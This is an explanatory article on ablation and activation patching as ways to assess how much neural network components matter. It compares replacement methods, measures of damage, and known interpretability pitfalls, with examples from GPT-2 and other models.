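# Ablation methods for assessing component importance in neural networks

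## What ablation is and what it measures

Ablation measures how much a trained neural network depends on one of its parts. An experimenter removes or neutralises the part, runs the altered network on a set of inputs without retraining it, and compares its performance with that of the intact network. The word comes from medicine and neuroscience, where it means the removal or destruction of tissue. The ablated part can be as small as a single weight or as large as every attention layer in a language model.

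### Networks, losses and components

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into scores for the possible answers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a number that rises as the answers get worse) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token.

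A network can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some examples out of training. The average loss on these held-out examples is the validation loss. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports validation losses on web text of 3.10 for OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and 2.56 for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). Undoing the logarithm in the loss shows that the smaller model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 4.5%, and the larger one nearly 8%.

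A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can remove. The most basic is the neuron, or unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply a small grid of weights called a filter at every position of the image. The responses form another grid, called a feature map, and removing a filter means blanking its whole map.

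*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layout of transformers, the design behind modern language models, in the form that most later work on ablation assumes. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running sum that every later part reads from and adds to. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, copying information from one token's position to another's and adding it to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a bank of ordinary neurons, then processes each position separately and adds its own output. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these into probabilities. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Because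 heads and MLP blocks contribute by addition, an experimenter can easily remove one by dropping or replacing its term in the sum. A component can also be a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons.

### Why validation loss does not reveal importance

Validation loss depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks with the same outputs on the validation set have the same loss, even if one uses a single neuron to recognise cats and the other uses a hundred. A loss of 3.10 for GPT-2 small therefore doesn't show which of its 144 attention heads contributed to that result.

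The measured effect of an ablation is also an average over inputs, so a few inputs can account for most of it. Baroni and colleagues built a version of GPT-2 XL without one of its standard processing steps. Its loss on held-out web text was 2.51, close to the original's 2.56. On The Pile, a different collection of text, the modified model's mean loss was 130 and the original's was 2.44, but their median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Nearly all of the difference in means came from a very small number of sequences on which the modified model was extremely overconfident.

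Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) point out in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* that scores on standard benchmarks have the same limitation. They studied hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with a substitute whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A good benchmark score does not show whether such a model uses both mechanisms or only one, so they removed each in turn to find out.

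### The ablation loss gap

The quantity that such an experiment yields is a subtraction. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call it the ablation loss gap. For a component A,

Δ = P(network without A) − P(network),

where P is the average loss. A large positive gap means that the network does much worse without A. The formula is short, but neither term has a value until the experimenter has settled four things.

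Measuring the gap requires a fixed network, a dataset, a metric, and a replacement for A's output. Only A's value changes, and every other weight stays as training left it, since otherwise the two terms would describe different networks. The dataset may be general text or a narrow task, and a component can matter a great deal on one and hardly at all on the other. For the metric, Li and Janson score the ablated network against the intact network's own predictions, so the gap measures how far the removal moves the output, for better or worse. The common alternative is to score both networks against the correct answers, in which case the gap is negative when the network does better without A. A's output needs a replacement because the later layers still expect an input. This can be zero or A's average output, among other options, and the choice can change the gap considerably.

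One of the models Borobia and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 24 layers, of which 6 use ordinary attention and 18 use the linear substitute. A layer normally adds its output to the residual stream, giving h + f(h). To ablate a layer, they passed h on unchanged. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the intact model had a loss of 2.03. Removing the attention layers raised the loss to 6.44, a gap of 4.41, and removing the linear layers raised it to 12.50, a gap of 10.47. So the model uses both mechanisms, and the linear layers seem to matter more for predicting text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options, removing attention lowered accuracy more. Accuracy fell from 48.9% to 21.4% without attention and to 25.0% without the linear layers, though both scores are about what guessing would give. The two ablations also removed different numbers of layers, 18 linear against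 6 attention, and removing each layer also removed its feed-forward neurons. Each gap is specific to the network, dataset, metric and removal method used.

### From lesions to relevance scores

Neuroscientists were using ablation long before artificial neural networks existed. In a lesion study, they destroy a piece of neural tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. Ablating a group of neurons beneath the visual cortex in cats, for instance, revealed their role in the development of ocular dominance, the preference of visual cells for one eye. Ablating one neuron at a time is technically hard in a living brain. In an artificial network, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, experimenters can silence any neuron and record the effect on all the others. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence,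 introduced the term "ablation" to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

The ablation loss gap appeared in 1989 in Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization*, under the name "relevance". They wanted to identify which units in a network mattered. Large outgoing weights are a poor guide because their effects may cancel, the units they feed may already be close to their maximum, or the original unit's output may be so nearly constant that a fixed number could replace it. Mozer and Smolensky therefore defined a unit's relevance as the training-set error without the unit minus the error with it.

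In one test, a small network had four inputs, A to D. The answer depended only on A, but B and C were correlated with the answer. Training gave A, B and C sizeable weights of 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83. Relevance scores, based on the effect of removing each input, were 5.36 for A and close to zero for the others, which showed that the network needed only A even though its weights also reflected the correlations in the data.

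Computing relevance exactly takes a full pass through the data for every unit. To avoid this, Mozer and Smolensky gave each unit a coefficient, set to 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and estimated the effect of removing the unit from the slope of the error at 1. They also found that the ranking of units depended on the error measure. In a network where one hidden unit handled a rule covering fifteen cases and another handled a single exception, a linear error gave the rule unit a much higher relevance (1.49 against 0.17), while the usual squared error ranked the exception unit slightly higher.

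Mozer and Smolensky wanted to understand networks as well as trim them, while *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, concentrated on trimming. The paper defines the saliency of a weight as the change in the error when the weight is deleted, and estimates it as hu²/2, where u is the weight's value and h is the curvature of the error with respect to that weight. The estimate assumes that training ends near a minimum, where the slope is zero, so the error grows with the square of the change in a weight, and deleting a weight changes it by u. On a network for reading handwritten digits, the sum of these estimates matched the real increase in error until about 800 of the 2,578 free parameters had been deleted. After that the two diverged, partly because the estimate treats each deletion as independent of the others.

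Pruning uses the same arithmetic as ablation, but its aim is a smaller network that works as well. Le Cun and colleagues therefore retrained the network after each round of deletions. With retraining, they could delete some 1,500 parameters, about 60%, with almost no loss of performance. This achieves the engineering goal, but it is much less informative about what the original network was using, because retraining changed the remaining weights.

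Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, then removed the 20 units of its first hidden layer one at a time. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing a third lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly because the network stopped recognising the digit 1. Removing a fourth lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

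### Ablation and retraining

In most machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" instead means retraining the system from scratch without some part and measuring how much worse it performs. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes removing one input feature from a model that interprets telescope data, retraining on the remaining features, and measuring the fall in performance. An advantage of this method is that the retrained model has learned to work without the feature, whereas a network with a part removed after training has to process internal signals unlike any that occurred during training. However, retraining shows whether a network can learn to do without a part, while ablating a trained network shows whether that particular network relies on it.

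A trained model can depend completely on a component that it could learn to do without almost entirely. In GPT-2, LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before it enters each block, dividing it by a number computed separately for each token. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced that number with a fixed average in GPT-2 small. When he did this everywhere at once, the model broke irreparably, and its loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN. When he did it one layer at a time, with a little further training after each step, the loss ended at 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues repeated this for every size of GPT-2 and concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. That is a fair conclusion about what such networks can learn to do without,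 but not about the original GPT-2, which does not work at all if the step is frozen.

Damaged image networks recover just as readily with further training. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier, and then resumed training. After one pass through the training data, the network's top-five accuracy (how often the correct label is among its top five guesses) was within one percentage point of the original. When they removed about 80% of a layer's filters, it recovered to within four points.

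The size of the disagreement between removal and retraining can depend on details of the network's design. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that the two differ by roughly a factor of ten in some sequence-labelling networks. These networks normalise their signals with statistics pooled along the whole sequence. Removing one component therefore also cuts a path that other components share, and the measured damage includes both losses.

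### Ablation and activation patching

Activation patching, the method most easily confused with ablation, replaces the information in a component instead of removing it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation overwritten by the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Setting the component to zero would also have destroyed any information it held about the prompt's language or sentence type, so a drop in performance would have been harder to interpret.

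In practice, ablation and patching overlap. Some researchers use the two names interchangeably, and one common form of ablation replaces a component's value with its value on another, randomly chosen input, which is effectively patching. The difference is sharper when ablation means editing the weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) stresses that a patch changes one computation on one input, while an edit to the weights changes every computation the network makes from then on. The paper constructs networks in which several components carry the same information. Patching any one of these components flips the network's decision, but ablating any one of them does not. An ablation only removes a component's contribution, whereas a patch can replace it with a contribution to the opposite answer.

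### Necessity and sufficiency

Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in this field often propose that a circuit, a small set of components and their connections, produces a particular behaviour. Testing this requires checking separately whether the circuit is necessary and whether it is sufficient. It is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed.

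Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy cases. If a behaviour needs both A and B, removing either one destroys it, so each is necessary but not sufficient. If either A or B is enough, each is sufficient, but removing only one changes nothing. An experimenter who ablated each separately and saw no effect might dismiss both, even though removing the pair would end the behaviour. Real networks contain arrangements like this. As *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes, other components can adjust after a removal, causing ablation to underestimate the removed component's importance.

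*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of taking a successful patch as proof that a set of components is *the* mechanism, since other pathways may do the job equally well. Two tests of sufficiency are also in use, one stricter than the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the more lenient one, in which researchers run the network on an input without the relevant information, patch in the component's activation from an input that has it, and see whether the behaviour appears. If the component is late in the network, the patched activation already includes the effects of earlier components. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy examples, a neuron completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", but only because an earlier attention head has passed it the word "Nobel". Patching in the neuron's output restores the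 answer, but the neuron would fail the stricter test, in which everything else is ablated, because it would no longer receive "Nobel" from that head.

Even a clear ablation result depends on the inputs used. If ablating a component destroys a behaviour, that component was necessary under the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a different component might compensate on other data.

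### The indirect object identification task

Much of the work on ablating language models uses the same small test case, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, meaning the person who receives something. The task suits ablation because a simple procedure solves it (find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, give the one that remains) and because sentences are easy to produce in bulk. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

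Wang and colleagues scored the model mainly by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". A positive value means that the right name is more probable, and zero means that the two are equally probable. The average across 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are neither name. Wang and colleagues went on to propose a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task.

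## Choosing what replaces the removed component

Researchers commonly choose among six replacements for a removed component's output. In the table, A(x) is the component's output on an input x, x′ is another input drawn at random from the same dataset, and E is an average over such inputs.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | How does the network perform if the component contributes nothing? |
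| Mean ablation | E[A(x′)] | How much does the network need the component's output to vary between inputs? |
| Resample ablation | A(x′) | How much damage follows if the component responds to the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched input without the information under study | Does the network use this particular information from the component? |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²) | How sensitive is the network to random errors of size σ here? |
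| Optimal ablation | a\*, the constant that gives the ablated network the lowest loss | How well could the network do with no information from the component? |

### What each replacement costs

Zero ablation needs no data. In a transformer, where components add their outputs to the residual stream, zeroing a component is equivalent to deleting it from the model, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a constant (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). But zero may be a very unusual value for the component. If its output always lies between 40 and 60, later layers have never received anything like 0 from it.

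Mean ablation takes one pass through the data to compute the average. A carelessly computed average can still leak information. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 IOI sentences, separately for each position. Only the longest sentence reaches the last position, so the average there would have been that sentence's own value. They avoided this by pooling all the later positions.

Resample ablation always inserts a value that the component produces on another input. The result depends on which input is drawn, so the experimenter has to average over many draws. The experimenter also has to cut or pad inputs of different lengths so that their positions line up.

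Counterfactual ablation takes human effort instead of computing time. For the IOI task, the matched input is the same sentence with its names replaced by random names that are all different, so no name repeats and the sentence has no correct answer. The rest of the sentence stays the same, which makes the test precise. But for many behaviours, including predicting ordinary text, nobody knows how to build such pairs. A variant, counterfactual mean ablation, inserts the component's average over the matched inputs.

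Adding noise requires choosing σ, and no value is obviously right. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds noise to the vectors that represent the key words of a prompt, with three times the standard deviation of such vectors in the dataset. It pairs each noise experiment with one that replaces the key words with other words. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), which studies image networks, instead scales the noise to the variance of each unit's own activations. Noise doesn't fully remove anything. If σ is small, most of A(x) survives, and if σ is large, the component's output may be unlike any that occurred in training.

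Optimal ablation takes the most compute for a single component. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the replacement constant by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. Each component therefore needs its own small training run, and the resulting constant is valid only for the dataset and loss used to find it.

### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half, and the rest of the network squares this value, so the intact network outputs 1 or 9. Let the damage be the squared difference between the ablated and intact networks' outputs.

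- Zero ablation makes the output 0 every time. The damage is 1 on half of the inputs and 81 on the other half, or 41 on average.
- Resample ablation inserts the correct value half of the time, which does no damage. Otherwise it turns a 1 into a 9 or a 9 into a 1, with a damage of 64. The average is 32.
- Mean ablation inserts 2, so the output is 4. The damage is 9 or 25, and the average is 17.
- Optimal ablation inserts √5, about 2.24, so the output is 5, halfway between 1 and 9. The damage is 16 on every input.

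The mean is suboptimal here only because squaring is nonlinear. Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant if the rest of the network is linear and the loss is a squared distance.

Adding noise gives an average damage of 20σ² + 3σ⁴, which can take almost any positive value depending on σ. It is 423 for σ = 3, 23 for σ = 1 and only 5.2 for σ = 0.5. The last figure is lower than the optimal 16 because such small noise leaves 1 and 3 easy to tell apart, so the network keeps most of the information that the ablation should have removed.

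### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson explain such differences by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage caused by information that the replacement value adds. The value may be typical of a different input, so that the network produces output suited to that input. It may also conflict with the information in other components, which can put later layers into states that never arose in training.

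Li and Janson illustrate the difference between removing a component's information and replacing it with false information. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. The intact network gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the component's information were merely removed, the best remaining answer would be 50% for each label. Li and Janson measure loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and this answer has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

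An experimenter measuring how much the component's information matters therefore wants to delete all of that information while spoofing as little as possible. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, so that it carries no information about the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total, while noise and counterfactual ablation are partial because A(x) + ε and A(π(x)) still depend on x.

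Among total ablations, optimal ablation always gives the smallest gap, and the proof is short. Let g(a) be the ablation loss gap when the component's value is fixed at a for every input. A total ablation draws a from some distribution, without regard to the input. Because the draw and the input are independent, the gap it produces is E[g(a)], an average of g over the values drawn. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that g takes anywhere, and optimal ablation uses the constant where g is smallest:

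Δ_opt = min g(a) ≤ E[g(a)] = Δ.

The proof fails for partial ablations because the choice of a then depends on the input. The example with σ = 0.5 shows that partial ablations can do less damage.

Optimal ablation loses as much information as any other total ablation, so lost information cannot explain any excess over the optimal gap. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess to spoofing. In the worked example, the excess is 25 for zero ablation, 16 for resample ablation and 1 for mean ablation. Even the optimal gap may include some spoofing, since every value the component could take might pass false information to later layers.

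### How much the choice matters in GPT-2

Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task by ablating each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, one at a time. They used counterfactual ablation as the standard for comparison, reasoning that a well-matched input causes little conflict with the rest of the network.

| Method | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
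|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about two thirds of the gap under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the gap under zero ablation are excess over the optimum. The methods also rank the components differently. Zero ablation has a rank correlation of 0.590, where 1 means the same order, so a list of the most important heads would look quite different under zero and counterfactual ablation.

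Optimal and counterfactual ablation agree less closely than one would expect from their correlation of 0.907. Their gaps are nearly equal for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal one. So the two methods must disagree sharply about some of the components with large gaps, which are the ones researchers care about most. Li and Janson think that counterfactual ablation also causes some spoofing, and if so, it is an inaccurate benchmark for those components.

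### No fixed ranking below the optimum

The proof shows that optimal ablation does the least damage, but it does not rank the other methods. In the IOI results zero ablation does the most damage on average, and García-Carrasco and colleagues found something similar when they pruned GPT-2 small. They worked backwards from the last layer, ablating one component at a time and permanently deleting it if the model's predictions barely changed. On a task that involved completing acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer", mean ablation let them shrink the model by 33%, leaving only two attention heads and all the MLP blocks, and it still got every test case right. With zero ablation they could remove only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. They suggest that a zero is more likely to put later components into unfamiliar states.

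Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they removed growing numbers of feature maps, setting the maps to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

They do not explain the result, but one plausible cause is the type of unit. Their networks used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is the most common output for many units. For example, a unit might output 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the other, in a network that outputs 1 if the unit exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The unit's mean is 1, which is above the threshold, so mean ablation makes the network wrong on 90% of inputs. Zero ablation makes it wrong on 10%, and resampling on 18%. The mean is the worst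 choice here because the unit never outputs 1, and the network treats 1 the same as 10.

### When the best achievable performance is the wrong measure

Li and Janson derive optimal ablation by asking how well the network could have done on the task without the component. This is a sensible question about information, but experimenters often ask other questions.

An engineer who wants to delete attention heads from a model needs to know how the model will perform without them. The zero gap measures this directly, and so does the mean gap if the engineer can leave a constant in place of each head. Damage caused by spoofing still counts, because it will also occur in the smaller model.

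Optimal ablation also doesn't measure constant contributions. Suppose that a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every IOI sentence, and that this vector raises the scores of all names over other words. The best constant is that vector, so the optimal, mean and resample gaps are all zero. Yet the model might stop predicting names altogether without the head, and zeroing is the only total ablation in the table that would reveal this. By Li and Janson's definition, the whole zero-ablation gap would count as spoofing, which seems wrong for a head that contributes to the predictions. The optimal gap is better understood as the value of what the component conveys about differences between inputs in the dataset. The same head could have a large optimal gap on a wider dataset in which only some texts call for a name.

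A researcher may also care about only one piece of the information a component carries. For example, a head might carry both the position of a name and the type of sentence. Every total ablation destroys both, but a counterfactual input can change the position and keep the sentence type.

The choice is easier for networks trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen components at each training step. Later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information, so zero ablation causes little spoofing. Li and Janson nevertheless advise against retraining a network with dropout to study it. Retraining changes the network, and dropout encourages it to spread each computation over many components, which makes each component's gap small and hard to interpret.

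### States the network never normally enters

A replacement value can be ordinary for one neuron but incompatible with the values of the others in its layer. All the neurons in a layer respond to the same input, so one neuron's value can usually be inferred from the others. Changing that neuron alone then creates a state that no real input would cause. Li and Janson conclude that nearly any intervention on an internal component creates such a state.

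Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching single coordinates from one natural activation into another will eventually produce a point outside the region of natural activations, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives an activation r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three widely used intervention methods on real models, and all three produced activations outside the natural distribution.

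They call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't change the output of later layers. When a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, any change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. These changes make up the null space of W. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output when activated.

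Grant and colleagues build a small network to show how this can mislead. Three ReLUs feed into a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and inputs of class B activate none of the three. The experimenter takes the difference between the two classes' average activations and adds it to the activations of two class B examples. The network now classifies both as A, but for one of them the entire score comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The change in classification therefore doesn't show that the network uses this difference to recognise class A.

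An intervention can also look safe in one context and not in another. In an extended version of the same network, the patched example is classified as A until a separate context signal passes 0.75, and then as a third class, C. Without the patch, the signal would have to reach 1 before the network could answer C. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

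How much an unnatural network state matters depends on the claim. A report that zeroing a head raises the loss by 0.2 is true whatever states the network passes through, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head carries 0.2 worth of information if most of the increase comes from an unnatural state. Such states usually exaggerate a component's importance in ablation, while in patching they may produce the answer the experimenter hoped for.

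### The dormant-pathway illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a case of this kind in a popular refinement of activation patching. Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, subspace patching replaces only the part that lies along one direction v. To patch from input x′ into input x, the experimenter measures both activations along v and adds the difference:

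h_patched = h(x) + (v·h(x′) − v·h(x))v, where v has length 1.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although a nonzero value would change the output.

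Suppose we patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected and dormant values and leaves out the third. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x′ exactly, although the patch didn't change the value that normally carries the signal. The disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction turns that difference into a change in the dormant value, which does affect the output.

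Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They chose an MLP block in layer 8 that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent, to find the direction in the block's activations that best changed which of the two names the model preferred. They measured success as the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference, where 0% means no effect and anything above 100% means that the average patch reverses the model's preference. Patching the block's whole activation scored −8%, so it slightly helped the correct answer, while patching the single direction scored 46.7%. A much larger effect from a part than from the whole is suspicious, and when they removed the portion of the direction in the null space of the block's output weights, the score fell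 to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, scoring 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so good directions will often have a null-space portion too. Their example is the toy network's third value, which does carry the signal. If they remove its null-space portion, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer.

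That calculation depends on the direction's length. Removing the null-space portion shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened version. Scaling it back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated this way, because this network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden values, and the test reduces every direction to that one. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to distinguish good directions from bad ones.

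Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. The direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A ratio of logit differences can also be large when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. Makelov and colleagues argue that a 46.7% shift is still substantial, since several components usually share a signal and three such shifts together would reverse the answer. In a second experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction might not work for other pairs.

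The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they too found the position of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, where 70% of answers changed, and hardly at all in the MLP block, where 4% did. Neither group thinks this block normally carries the information. The useful lesson for anyone using the method is to compare the effect of the direction with that of the whole component, and to be suspicious if the direction has the larger effect.

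### Testing for pernicious cases

It is hard to check whether a test can detect interventions that succeed for the wrong reason, because in a real network nobody knows which interventions those are. To create known cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every ordinary prompt in the experiment and become active only when an intervention creates an unusual state. Switching them off shows exactly which interventions relied on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions.

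The obvious test, measuring how far the altered activation lies from natural ones, failed to detect successes that came from the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each test by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on average across the models and types of pathway. Successes that used a planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones.

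Their own test instead reruns the model with every neuron in later layers held within the range it shows on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. This was the easy case, because holding neurons in range nearly switches such a pathway off. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the test recovered part of the drop, but not for every model and task.

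Liu and Chen also applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B this reached about 30% in one setting, where they barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. This suggests the problem is rare for simple interventions and more serious for optimised ones. In models with planted pathways that the test could detect, 81% to 100% of ordinary DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly from those pathways.

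This result is also relevant to optimal ablation, although Liu and Chen did not test that method. Optimal ablation also searches for a constant that has a particular effect on the output, and the best constant may be a value that the component never produces, like the √5 in the worked example. A constant cannot carry information about the input, but it could lower the gap by activating something that is normally inactive.

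### Choosing a method and reporting a second

The choice of replacement should depend on the question. Counterfactual ablation is the best choice for testing whether a component carries a particular piece of information, provided that good matched inputs exist. Optimal ablation is the most defensible choice for measuring how much the component's information matters overall, and mean ablation is an approximation that needs little compute and works well when the rest of the network is close to linear. Zero ablation suits questions about deleting the component. Noise is best kept for questions about sensitivity, and results should be given for several values of σ.

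Using a second method that fails in a different way makes the result much easier to interpret. If the zero gap is large and the mean gap is close to zero, the component probably contributes a constant, or else setting it to zero disrupts later layers. In either case, the network doesn't need the component to tell these inputs apart. If the mean gap is large but the optimal gap is small, the mean itself causes most of the damage. If the optimal gap is also large, the evidence that the component is important is much stronger.

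Using only one replacement method can leave the cause of a performance drop unclear. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of about five to ten attention heads in models trained to reason step by step. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing the heads they had linked to trivia questions reduced the scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to exactly 0. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the corresponding group raised two of the scores and slightly lowered the other two. The smaller model may need what those heads compute, or the zeros themselves may have stopped it from producing usable text. Repeating the ablation with the heads' mean outputs would have helped distinguish these explanations.

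A report should also give enough detail to reproduce the replacement: the dataset behind each average, whether each position has its own average, the number of resampled inputs, and the size of any noise. For optimal ablation, the experimenter should fit the constant on one set of inputs and measure the gap on another, because a constant fitted to a small sample can make the gap look smaller than it is.

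## Choosing how to measure the damage

After choosing a replacement, the experimenter must choose how to score the ablated network. The same ablation can look harmless by one measure and severe by another, because every measure discards part of the network's output. Researchers commonly use seven measures.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against true labels | Average of −log(probability of the right answer) | Gains on some inputs that cancel losses on others |
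| Divergence from the intact network | How far the ablated network's full set of probabilities has moved | Whether the predictions became better or worse |
| Probability of the right answer | The probability itself | Changes when the probability is already close to 0 or 1 |
| Logit difference | Score of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one | Changes that affect both answers equally |
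| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which the right answer comes first | Changes too small to alter the top answer |
| Rank of the right answer | Its position among all possible answers | Changes in confidence that leave the order alone |
| Quality of generated text | Score for a complete written answer | Whether the skill, the format or the fluency failed |

### The same change on different scales

Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" in every sentence, and that no other answers are possible. Ablating the head then has these effects on two sentences, one easy and one hard:

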